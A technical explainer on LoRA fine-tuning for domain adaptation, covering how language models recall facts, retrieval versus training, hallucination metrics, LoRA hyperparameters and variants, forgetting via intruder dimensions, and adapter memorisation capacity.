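# LoRA fine-tuning for specialised domains and its limits for factual knowledge

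## Where a language model's facts come from and what counts as a hallucination

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) specialises a language model with relatively little compute by freezing its existing weights and training a small set of new ones alongside them. People use it to adapt general-purpose models to law, medicine, finance or one company's documents. Many hope the adapted model will also learn the field's facts, so that it can answer without looking anything up. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how a language model acquires facts and on what counts as getting a fact wrong.

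Suppose a firm wants a model to answer employees' questions about its policy manual. Someone asks how many days of unused leave they can carry into next year. The current manual allows five. The 2023 edition, still on the shared drive, allowed ten. The firm never published either edition, so no model on the market has been trained on them.

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. It computes those probabilities using numbers called weights, and even a small current model has billions of them.

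In pretraining, developers run a very large amount of text through the model and, at each position, adjust the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not especially likely to answer questions. Instruction training then uses examples of requests paired with good responses, and a further stage usually shifts the model's outputs towards those human raters prefer. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, call the result of these later stages the instruct model, which is the version most people have used. These stages can greatly change how a model responds. Guruprakash and Krithika (2026), in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, note that human annotators preferred the answers of an instruction-trained model with 1.3 billion weights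 to those of the base GPT-3 model, which had 175 billion.

Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model, usually on a much smaller and narrower collection of text. Instruction training is one kind. Another is continued pretraining, in which the firm would run its manual through the model as plain text and train it to predict the next token, as before. Full fine-tuning updates all the model's weights. LoRA keeps those weights frozen and trains far fewer parameters, in the form of a pair of small matrices for each adapted layer. The model adds the product of each pair to that layer's frozen weights.

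### Attention layers, MLP layers and where recall happens

Almost every current language model is a transformer, which is a stack of blocks (32 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B), each containing an attention layer and an MLP layer. Papers often call the whole block a layer. The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token in the text, and each layer adds to that vector. An attention layer moves information between positions by computing what it adds to a token's vector from the vectors of that token and earlier tokens. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) works on each token's vector x separately. It multiplies x by a matrix W₁, applies a simple non-linear function σ, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂, so it adds W₂σ(W₁x).

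*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that this formula works like a memory. In that account, each row of the first matrix responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching column of the second adds whatever tends to follow that pattern. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example, a sentence about Michael Jordan whose next word should be "basketball". An attention layer carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The MLP layers there combine the two names into a feature for the player, and the weights leading out of that feature add "basketball" to the vector. Another attention layer then carries this to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

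The main evidence for that picture came from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Meng, Bau and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal, so a prompt about the Space Needle, for example, would lead the model to output "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one clean internal value, from one layer at one token, and measured how much of the probability returned. Restoring an MLP layer's output at the last token of the name recovered as much as 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention layer's output at the same token. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

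Meng and colleagues also edited facts directly, changing one MLP matrix just enough to make the model associate the Space Needle with Paris, for example. In a test on 10,000 records, the new answer appeared 99.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6% on the same measure.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that early MLP layers load many attributes of the subject at once, and later attention layers extract the one needed to answer the question. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the noise-and-restore experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B and again found that MLP layers contributed more than attention layers, with the widest gap in blocks 3 to 10. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models and found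 the same pattern in the GPT and Llama families, but in models built on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention layers contributed more than MLP layers. The study used only 100 facts per model, and in one test, corrupting the suspect attention layers hardly affected recall. An effect appeared only when the researchers blanked out those layers' contributions altogether.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, go further and call the notion that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They took prompts such as one asking for Angela Merkel's mother tongue and let only some blocks process Merkel's name, while the skipped blocks got the values for Bill Gates. They then searched for a set of blocks that still produced "German" but would fail if any block were removed. Such a set averaged about six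 blocks in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, often with gaps, and in more than 80% of cases the search found a second, longer route higher in the stack. They do not know whether the models normally use these spare routes. Because the experiment switches whole blocks on and off, it also can't show how attention and MLP divide the work inside a block. The results do undermine the hope of finding a single layer that stores a given fact. MLP layers probably do much of the recall in most models, spread over several blocks, which matters when choosing the layers to attach an adapter to.

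### Stored facts that do not come out

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. Researchers usually measure it with closed-book tests, which give the model a question without any documents. Open-book tests provide the documents too. A wrong closed-book answer doesn't show whether the fact is missing from the weights or is stored there but the model failed to recall it.

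*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) uses a model's answers to distinguish facts it never encoded from facts it encoded but cannot recall. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, the model was given the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and asked for the missing piece either as a completion or as a question. A fact counts as encoded if the model gets one of these two right more than half the time. It counts as known only if the model passes the same bar on all four of a set of questions without the passage, two in the original direction and two reversed (for example, which club hosted the first Oasis gig, and which band played its first gig at that club). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. Letting them reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts they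 had encoded but could not recall directly.

Some of this gap comes from the definitions, since one success out of two is much easier to achieve than four out of four. But the distinction still applies to the firm, whose engineers could train a model on the manual, see it complete the manual's sentences perfectly, and then find that it fails when an employee asks about leave in their own words.

### Prompt, retrieval or training

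There are three ways to give the model the leave rule. The simplest is to paste the manual into the prompt, which works as long as the manual fits and the firm is willing to pay to process it with every question. The second is to search the manual for the few relevant passages and paste in only those. The third is to train the rule into the weights, so that the model can answer closed-book, without searching the manual. But a new edition then requires new training, and training can damage facts the model already had.

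The second way is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline, most of which is ordinary search engineering. The firm first cuts its documents into passages. Longer passages keep more context but bring in more noise, while shorter ones are more precise but take more computation to search. When a question arrives, the system may rewrite it, for example from "can I keep my holidays" to "maximum carry-over of annual leave". A retriever then scores the passages. Sparse retrievers match words. Dense retrievers turn the question and passages into vectors and compare them, so they can link "holidays" with "annual leave". Hybrid retrievers do both. A second model often reranks the best candidates, and some systems also trim them. The remaining passages go into the prompt with the question and, usually,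 an instruction to rely on them. The model then writes its answer, which the system may check against the passages.

If none of the passages contains the answer, that is a retrieval failure. A passage that looks relevant but doesn't contain the answer, such as the section on sick leave, is a distractor. Guruprakash and Krithika remark that RAG moves the reliability problem to the retriever, because a model given the wrong passage will faithfully quote it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) reported an early measurement using a version of GPT-3. Retrieval corrected the model's answer on 17% of the questions, and the top passage contained the answer in 88% of those cases. On another 10%, retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the top passage contained the answer in only 14% of those cases.

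However, *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) reports that models often give answers the retrieved passages do not support, even when retrieval quality is high. Cuconasu and colleagues give an example in which the question was who played the Penguin in the television series *Batman*. The first passage named Burgess Meredith for the series and Danny DeVito for the film. The base version of Llama 2 7B answered Meredith. The chat version, in its standard prompt format, wrote that it was relying on the documents and answered DeVito.

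### False answers and unsupported answers

Even with no documents involved, a language model can be expected to make up some answers, for statistical reasons. Producing true statements is at least as hard as sorting true statements from false ones, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a base model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on that sorting task. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn, so its error rate on them is high. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so a model tuned to do well on them will always offer an answer. The firm's leave rule never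 occurs in pretraining, but leave rules in general occur very often, so a model will tend to produce a believable number.

Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood, while people who build RAG systems tend to use it for an answer that the retrieved text does not support. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) defines faithfulness strictly by the retrieved text, excluding outside knowledge and whatever is in the model's weights, so that anyone can audit an answer by reading the passages. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts an answer as unfaithful if it conflicts with the passages or cannot be verified from them. An unfaithful answer can therefore be true. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) give the example of a model that correctly says who wrote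 *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, which may be right but is not in the source.

If the firm's retriever returns the 2023 edition and the model answers "ten days", the answer is faithful to its source but false. If the firm has trained the current manual into the model, the retriever may return only the section on sick leave while the model answers "five days". That answer is true but unfaithful, because an employee who clicks through to the source will find nothing about carry-over. Whether to allow such answers is a policy question for the firm. They help the person asking, but nothing on the screen shows whether the model made the number up.

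### How testers score the answers

The oldest measure compares strings. Strict exact match requires the answer to equal the reference after punctuation and articles are removed. Cuconasu and colleagues use a looser version, which only requires the reference to appear somewhere in the answer, and they acknowledge that it can mark correct answers wrong. For example, "five days" fails if the reference is "5 days". The looser version can also mark wrong answers correct, since "not five days but ten" contains "five days". Cuconasu and colleagues also count how often a model correctly declines to answer when the passages lack the answer, which string matching alone would treat as failure.

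Grading with a second model handles differences in wording better. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025) put 2,104 closed-book questions to 15 models and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each answer three times against a reference, as correct, incorrect, not attempted or unknown. Separating "not attempted" from "incorrect" changes the ranking. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of all questions correctly and GPT-5 55.7%, but GPT-5 declined more often (13.3% against 1.9%) and was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted, against 58.2% for o3.

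Neither method detects an unfaithful answer, because both compare the answer with a reference without using the passages. Detecting one requires a judge model to check each claim in the answer against the supplied text. Cheng and colleagues do this in a separate test on long documents, and they find that staying faithful to a text is quite distinct from answering correctly without one. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on the long-document test and 30.7% closed-book, while o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%.

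The judges for this kind of check are much less reliable. Cheng and colleagues compared theirs with human ratings of 320 responses, and the two they adopted agreed with the humans 76% and 72% of the time. A judge that approved everything would have agreed more often, since about 79% of the responses were grounded. They chose the two judges on a score that gives equal weight to the grounded class and the rarer ungrounded class, and a judge that approves everything does badly on that score. Differences of a few points in faithfulness between two systems are therefore not very reliable unless someone has checked the judge on the same sort of text.

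A model can also score well by saying almost nothing. Asked why revenue fell in the third quarter, it can reply that the company faced challenges, which any annual report will support. Cheng and colleagues therefore have the judges reject answers that dodge the request. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the scoring tool counted an answer as faithful if it did not contradict the passages. Systems with retrieval scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while the same set-up with no passages scored 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict. On that measure, the firm could raise its faithfulness score by deleting its manual from the system, even if the model then invented every number.

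## How a LoRA adapter changes a model

If the firm decides to train its leave policy into a model, LoRA is usually the cheapest method. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in *LoRA* (2021). They guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is far simpler than the model itself, because earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning still works when the weights can move only within a small random subspace.

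Nearly all of a transformer's weights sit in matrices like the W₁ and W₂ of an MLP layer. Take one such matrix W, which turns a vector of d_in numbers into a vector of d_out numbers. LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, so BA has the same shape as W and the model can add the two. The rank is r, and α is a constant the engineer picks before training. W stays frozen during training.

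Training otherwise works as in any fine-tuning. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the training text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Each training step computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each trainable number to lower the loss. This calculation runs backwards through the whole model, including the frozen matrices, but only A and B change. In a 32-block model, an adapter in block 5 is therefore trained to reduce an error measured only after 27 more blocks have processed its output.

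A starts as small random numbers and B as zeros, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for B is (α/r)GAᵀ and the gradient for A is (α/r)BᵀG, where G is the gradient for the full matrix. With only B at zero, B changes on the first step and A can change from the second. Changes to A may never matter much, though. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, prove for a simplified case (one adapted layer, one training example, a simplified optimiser) that the effect of changing A shrinks as the rank grows, so A ends up acting as a nearly fixed random projection and the learning happens in B.

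### What low rank means

Here is a rank-1 change to a matrix with four rows and four columns:

```
   B          A                  BA

   1                        3   0   1   2
   2    ×   3 0 1 2    =    6   0   2   4
   0                        0   0   0   0
  -1                       -3   0  -1  -2
```

Eight numbers determine all sixteen entries, and every row of BA is a multiple of the single row in A. Given an input vector x, A computes one number, 3x₁ + x₃ + 2x₄, and B adds a fixed multiple of that number to each output. So a rank-1 adapter detects one pattern and writes one response to it, much like a single entry in the MLP memories described earlier but without the non-linear step. A rank-16 adapter has sixteen such pairs. Some changes require a higher rank. For example, adding 1 to each diagonal entry of this matrix, which would adjust each output separately, requires rank 4.

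The saving is trivial for a matrix this small but very large for those in real models, because an adapter has d_in + d_out weights per unit of rank, while the matrix has d_in × d_out. In each block of Llama 3.1 8B, attention uses four matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much a token draws on each earlier token, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them. The MLP layer has three matrices, because Llama adds a "gate" matrix to the two in the earlier formula.

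| Matrix | Input → output size | Frozen weights | Adapter weights per unit of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 → 4,096 | 16.8 million | 8,192 |
| Key | 4,096 → 1,024 | 4.2 million | 5,120 |
| Value | 4,096 → 1,024 | 4.2 million | 5,120 |
| Output | 4,096 → 4,096 | 16.8 million | 8,192 |
| MLP gate | 4,096 → 14,336 | 58.7 million | 18,432 |
| MLP up | 4,096 → 14,336 | 58.7 million | 18,432 |
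| MLP down | 14,336 → 4,096 | 58.7 million | 18,432 |
| One block | | 218.1 million | 81,920 |

Over 32 blocks, the adapter has about 2.6 million weights at rank 1 and 42 million at rank 16, or roughly 0.5% of the model's weights. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the rank-16 adapter takes up 84 MB and the model about 16 GB. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives slightly higher totals for the same model, 3 million at rank 1 and 0.70 billion at rank 256, which are consistent with these figures if its count includes an adapter on the final layer that produces the token probabilities. Two-thirds of the adapter weights in the table belong to the MLP matrices, so the choice of target modules affects an adapter's size as well as what it can learn.

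LoRA also reduces the computation and memory needed for training. For a matrix of N rows and N columns, a step of full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications: N² to run the model forwards, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and N² to compute the gradient for W. LoRA skips the gradient for W and adds about 6Nr multiplications for A and B, which brings the total to slightly over two-thirds of that for full fine-tuning. The memory saving is larger because the optimiser keeps running statistics only for the weights it trains. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

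### Scaling, learning rate and batch size

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. If it is too low, the model learns little, and if it is too high, the loss blows up. Because of the factor 1/r in the LoRA equation, engineers mostly don't have to search for a new learning rate each time they change the rank. BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, and at the first step the expected change in each piece is the same. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the expected first update doesn't depend on the rank. When Thinking Machines Lab trained adapters of different ranks at the same learning rate, their early learning curves were so alike that the researchers worried the code was ignoring the rank because of a bug. In longer runs the best learning rate varied, but by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. Chen and colleagues calculate that without the 1/r,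 quadrupling the rank would require halving the learning rate.

The constant α behaves almost like a second learning rate, so Hu and colleagues fixed it instead of tuning it. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested α at 16, 32 and 64 on two Qwen models and two datasets, with the rank fixed at 64 and the learning rate at 0.001. An α of 32 gave the lowest loss in all four combinations, but the differences were under 0.01, which means the model's probability for the right token changed by less than 1%.

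LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a LoRA fine-tuning service, tuned both methods on 14 Llama and Qwen models and estimated that LoRA's rate should be 9.8 times as high. It has no good theoretical explanation for this ratio. The obvious derivation makes the ratio depend on model size, but in the experiments it didn't. For runs under about 100 steps the ratio seems to be nearer 15, probably because B starts at zero. Until B has grown, changes to A have almost no effect, so the adapter learns slowly at first. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA and then conclude that LoRA works badly.

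O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for customers, found a wider gap than Thinking Machines Lab did. Across nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, the best LoRA learning rate was 0.001 at every size, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. They tried rates in roughly threefold steps, so their estimate is only one step from Thinking Machines Lab's factor of 10. Their runs were short (5,000 examples, seen once), and they let the learning rate decay during training, while Thinking Machines Lab held it constant. At 0.001, a constant rate did worse than a decaying one in all six of their comparisons. Ten times the full fine-tuning rate is only a sensible starting point for a search.

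O'Neill and colleagues tuned both methods and found that full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA in all 72 comparisons, though LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Their datasets came from customers' tasks, such as support and leasing, so the 98% figure is weak evidence about whether an adapter can memorise a manual.

Batch size, the number of examples in each update, is the other setting that can mislead people. On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as batches grew, and raising the rank did not help. It suspects that training a product of two matrices is harder than training one matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, though. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, dispute the rule of thumb that smaller is always better. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on mathematics problems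 and found a best batch size. Accuracy varied by more than 10 points across batch sizes, even though they retuned the learning rate for each one. The best size grew with the amount of training data and hardly changed with the rank or the size of the model, so they suggest looking for it on a small model at low rank, using the full dataset.

A larger batch means fewer updates for the same amount of text. A higher learning rate can make up for this, within limits. In tests of Google's Gemma-3-1B reported in *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the best learning rate rose from 0.0002 at a batch size of 16 to 0.0011 at 128, while the best accuracy stayed at about 20%. With a batch size of 16, a rate of 0.002 reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

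### Merging, swapping and serving many adapters

Once training ends, the firm can compute W + (α/r)BA for each matrix and store the result in place of W. The merged model has the same shape as the original and runs at the same speed. Subtracting (α/r)BA recovers the original, and the firm can then add the product from a different adapter. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the documentation for its widely used PEFT library, describes commands for merging, unmerging and switching adapters, and for blending several in chosen proportions.

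Alternatively, a server can keep the adapter separate and compute its contribution during each request. This adds a little time to every request, but one copy of the model can then serve any number of adapters. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take 354 GB this way, compared with 35 TB for 100 full copies. A server can also process requests for different adapters in a single batch, which merged weights do not allow, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that popular serving programs now support this. The firm could therefore keep one adapter for the leave policy and another for its contracts. When a new edition of the manual comes out, it could delete the old policy adapter and train a new one on the original model.

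Adapters that haven't been merged into the model's weights can be slow on mixture-of-experts models, whose MLP layers contain many sub-networks ("experts") but use only a few for each token. Hugging Face warns that its library computes the adapter for every expert, including unused ones, and recommends merging the adapter into the weights before using the model.

Deleting an adapter restores the original model, but while the adapter is on, it can interfere with the model's old knowledge because it acts on every token, including those in questions unrelated to leave.

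### Variants

In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) compressed the frozen weights from 16 bits each to 4, which leaves only sixteen possible values. Because pretrained weights roughly follow a bell curve, they spaced those values so that each would represent about the same number of weights. During training the computer expands each matrix back to 16 bits when it needs it, and the adapter stays at 16 bits throughout. This cut the memory for fine-tuning a model with 65 billion weights from over 780 GB to under 48 GB, small enough for one graphics processor. For a model with 7 billion weights, a typical adapter took up 26 MB, against 5,048 MB for the compressed model. Since shrinking the adapter saved almost no memory, they could attach one to every layer.

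DoRA modifies LoRA by splitting the adapted matrix into a direction and a magnitude. LoRA changes the direction, while the magnitude is trained as a separate vector m. *CrossVLA* (2026), a study of robot-control models, gives the adapted matrix as W′ = m ⊙ (W + (α/r)BA)/‖W + (α/r)BA‖, where ⊙ multiplies each output by its own magnitude. At rank 32, DoRA added only about half a million trained weights to LoRA's 33.55 million, but peak memory in that implementation rose from 17.93 GB to 26.17 GB because it built the full matrix for every adapted layer. According to *ChainDoRA* (2026), engineers can still merge a DoRA adapter into the model.

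Two other variants change only the settings. LoRA+ gives B a higher learning rate than A. Rank-stabilised LoRA divides α by √r instead of r, so the adapter's contribution shrinks less quickly as the rank rises. With α at 32, going from rank 8 to rank 128 cuts the usual multiplier from 4 to 0.25, and the rank-stabilised one from about 11.3 to 2.8. Thinking Machines Lab shows that α, the two learning rates and the starting size of A have only two independent effects on training, and that both LoRA+ and a larger α at high rank amount to making A change more slowly relative to its starting size.

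A larger group of variants changes the starting values of A and B. PiSSA builds them from the strongest components of W, and MiLoRA from the weakest. OLoRA uses a different factorisation of W, and LoRA-GA uses the gradient on a sample of the training data. Because BA no longer starts at zero, these methods subtract its initial value from the frozen matrix so that the model's initial behaviour is unchanged. MiCA, a newer variant, fixes B to the weakest directions of W and trains only A, which starts at zero. Hugging Face recommends it mainly for continued pretraining on a base model followed by instruction training, a route open to the firm.

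Most of the published gains from such variants look doubtful. PiSSA and MiLoRA rest on opposite ideas, yet both reported improvements on the same benchmarks. Lee and Lee found that PiSSA beat MiLoRA with large batches and lost to it with small ones, and that each original paper had used batch sizes in the range that favoured its own method. Plain LoRA, at its best batch size, beat both on mathematics. Lee and colleagues compared nine variants with plain LoRA on a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model. After they tuned the learning rate for each method, all ten scored within 0.84 percentage points of one another. They also checked 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a single fixed learning rate. Their own tests used models with up to 13 billion weights and covered reasoning, code and following instructions, so a variant could still be better at absorbing facts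 or preserving old ones.

### How the change differs from full fine-tuning

An adapted model and a fully fine-tuned one can score the same on a task and still differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues compared the two in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) using singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into rank-1 pieces like the one shown earlier. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called the singular value. For each weight matrix, they checked whether the directions of the ten strongest pieces after fine-tuning resembled any in the original matrix.

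After full fine-tuning, the top singular vectors of the model's weight matrices nearly always pointed in much the same directions as those of the original. After LoRA, some pointed in directions almost unrelated to any in the original, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions. These appeared in Llama 2 7B at ranks up to at least 256, and were gone by rank 2,048 in a version trained on mathematics. Four LoRA variants, including LoRA+ and PiSSA, also produced them.

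Low rank itself probably explains much of this. If a change of a given overall size is spread evenly over 16 directions, each direction carries a quarter of the total size. If it is spread over 4,096, each carries only 1/64. A strong enough change in one direction becomes larger than the components already in the matrix. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) derived a threshold for when this happens and tested it on 9,840 layer scans. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the observed one on 82% of layers, and the changes from full fine-tuning stayed far below the threshold in every layer.

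The new directions, called intruder dimensions, seem to damage what the model already had. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting in Llama as lower scores on three general reasoning tests, and in RoBERTa, a small 2019 language model, as higher loss on its pretraining text. LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both did equally well on the new task. But in RoBERTa, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, and at high learning rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. To test whether intruder dimensions caused the forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix. In a version of Llama 2 7B trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made the forgetting worse.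 This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause some of the damage, though neither measure of forgetting shows whether a model still knows a particular fact.

The choice of α also affects this. With α fixed at 8, even very high ranks produced intruders and more forgetting than α = 2r did, though task scores were equal. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore favour α = 2r, which gives 128 at rank 64. O'Neill and colleagues found 32 best, but they never tried α above 64 and chose it by task loss, which does not measure forgetting. Setting α to 2r also fixes the multiplier at 2, so by Chen and colleagues' calculation the learning rate must fall as the rank rises.

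Repeated merging makes the problem worse. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Intruder dimensions from each task accumulated, and the LoRA models lost their earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned one, especially at low rank. This is a reason for the firm to train each year's adapter on the original model instead of last year's merged one.

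## Choosing the rank and the layers to adapt

Before training an adapter, the firm has to choose a rank and which matrices to adapt. Published advice conflicts on both choices, partly because researchers disagree about how much LoRA can learn compared with full fine-tuning.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) took the more pessimistic view in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama 2 7B on code and on mathematics, using up to 20 billion tokens of Python files or mathematical web pages for continued pretraining. For instruction training, they used 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, or 103 million tokens of mathematics problems with solutions. They adapted every matrix at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

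In "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less", LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at every rank in continued pretraining, and the gap widened with more data. After 20 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and rank 256 solved 22.4%, roughly what full fine-tuning had reached with a fifth of the data. In instruction training on code, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning at about 50%, but after four passes through the data rank 64 reached only 41.7% and rank 16 reached 35.8%. In instruction training on mathematics, rank 64 came within two points of full fine-tuning. The paper recommends LoRA for instruction training but not for continued pretraining.

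Thinking Machines Lab came to a more favourable view a year later. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, making one pass through an instruction dataset and a reasoning dataset, and compared their loss instead of scoring them on test problems. At high ranks, LoRA's loss curve matched that of full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. The lab attributes this to the adapter running out of capacity. Its loss keeps falling after that, but more slowly.

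Much of the disagreement comes from the amount of data. With base-2 logarithms, the total loss over a first pass through a dataset is the number of bits needed to write the dataset down for someone who already has the model. That is an upper limit on what the model must absorb to memorise the data, and according to Thinking Machines Lab it usually comes to about 1 bit per token. For the adapter's capacity, the lab cites an earlier estimate that neural networks can store 2 bits per weight.

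On those figures, a rank-256 adapter on a model with 7 billion weights has about 640 million weights and can hold 1.3 billion bits. Biderman and colleagues' 20 billion tokens of code would need about fifteen times that, so it is unsurprising that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning. A rank-16 adapter can hold 80 million bits, about as much as their instruction datasets contained, and it also did worse. But a rank-64 adapter could hold several times what it needed and still trailed by eight points on code, so capacity can't explain that result. One possible reason is that small differences in loss can lead to large differences in the programs a model writes.

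Baseten's *Practical LoRA Research* (2025) describes a narrower test, training Qwen3 4B to write clinical notes. With 30,000 training examples, ranks 1 and 4 did worse than full fine-tuning, while rank 8 and above matched it. This fits the capacity estimate quite well. Each example has about 1,000 output tokens and the final loss was about 0.7 bits per token, so the dataset holds roughly 22 million bits. A rank-4 adapter on that model can hold about 17 million bits and a rank-8 adapter 33 million. But the match may be partly luck, because Baseten's own formula assumes only 200 scored tokens per example, in which case rank 4 should have had plenty of capacity.

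### Measuring capacity in bits

The 2-bit figure came from whole models, and the figure for an adapter could easily differ, since an adapter can affect the output only through a frozen network. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured adapters directly in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They used random data because a model can predict a real sentence either by having memorised it or by knowing the language, and nobody can cleanly separate the two.

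They made sequences of 64 tokens, picking each token at random from a set of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits (2¹¹ = 2,048) and each sequence carries 704. A model with no information about a sequence needs at least 704 bits on average to encode it. After training an adapter on a batch of these sequences, they computed −log₂ p for each one, where p is the probability the model gives to the whole sequence. If the result was 100 bits, the adapter had stored 604 bits of that sequence. If it was more than 704, they counted zero. They enlarged the dataset until the total number of stored bits stopped rising, then divided the largest total by the number of adapter weights. As a check, they scored 1,024 random sequences that were not in the training data and measured almost no stored bits.

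Most of their tests used a model with 2.2 million weights, which they had pretrained on Wikipedia text and which was small enough to train for 256,000 steps.

| What they trained | Trained weights | Bits stored per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers only, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
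| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention layers only, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

An adapter therefore stores less per weight than full fine-tuning, but at rank 16 the difference is only 14%. Going from rank 1 to rank 16 multiplies the weights by 16 and the stored bits by about 23. These figures are slightly low because storage was still growing by 2–7% with each doubling of training time. On larger models, rank-1 adapters stored about 2.5 bits per weight in Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.0 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, and both figures were still rising when training stopped. The study did not include a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, but 2 bits per weight looks like a reasonable guess for random data.

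Pretraining didn't increase the adapter's storage capacity. A rank-16 adapter on a network with random weights at first stored only 0.71 bits per weight, because the network's outputs were too small to make any token much more likely than the rest. When Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number to scale up those outputs, storage rose to 3.23 bits per weight, slightly more than on the pretrained model with the same addition. The result might differ for real facts, since they connect to what the model learned in pretraining.

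LoRA adapters can memorise private data from their training sets. At 2 bits per weight, a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-weight model could hold about 10 megabytes of incompressible data. To test how much an adapter stores of the secrets in an ordinary fine-tuning set, Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5 0.5B with 2,000 questions about invented personnel records. Most could be answered by reading the prompt, but some had secret answers, such as a particular user's code, that appeared only in the training targets. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual kind, stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits of eight-digit ones. When an eight-digit number appeared once in the dataset, and so three times over the whole of training, the adapter stored 4.5 of its 26.4 bits. When the number appeared four times in the dataset, the adapter stored 18.9 bits.

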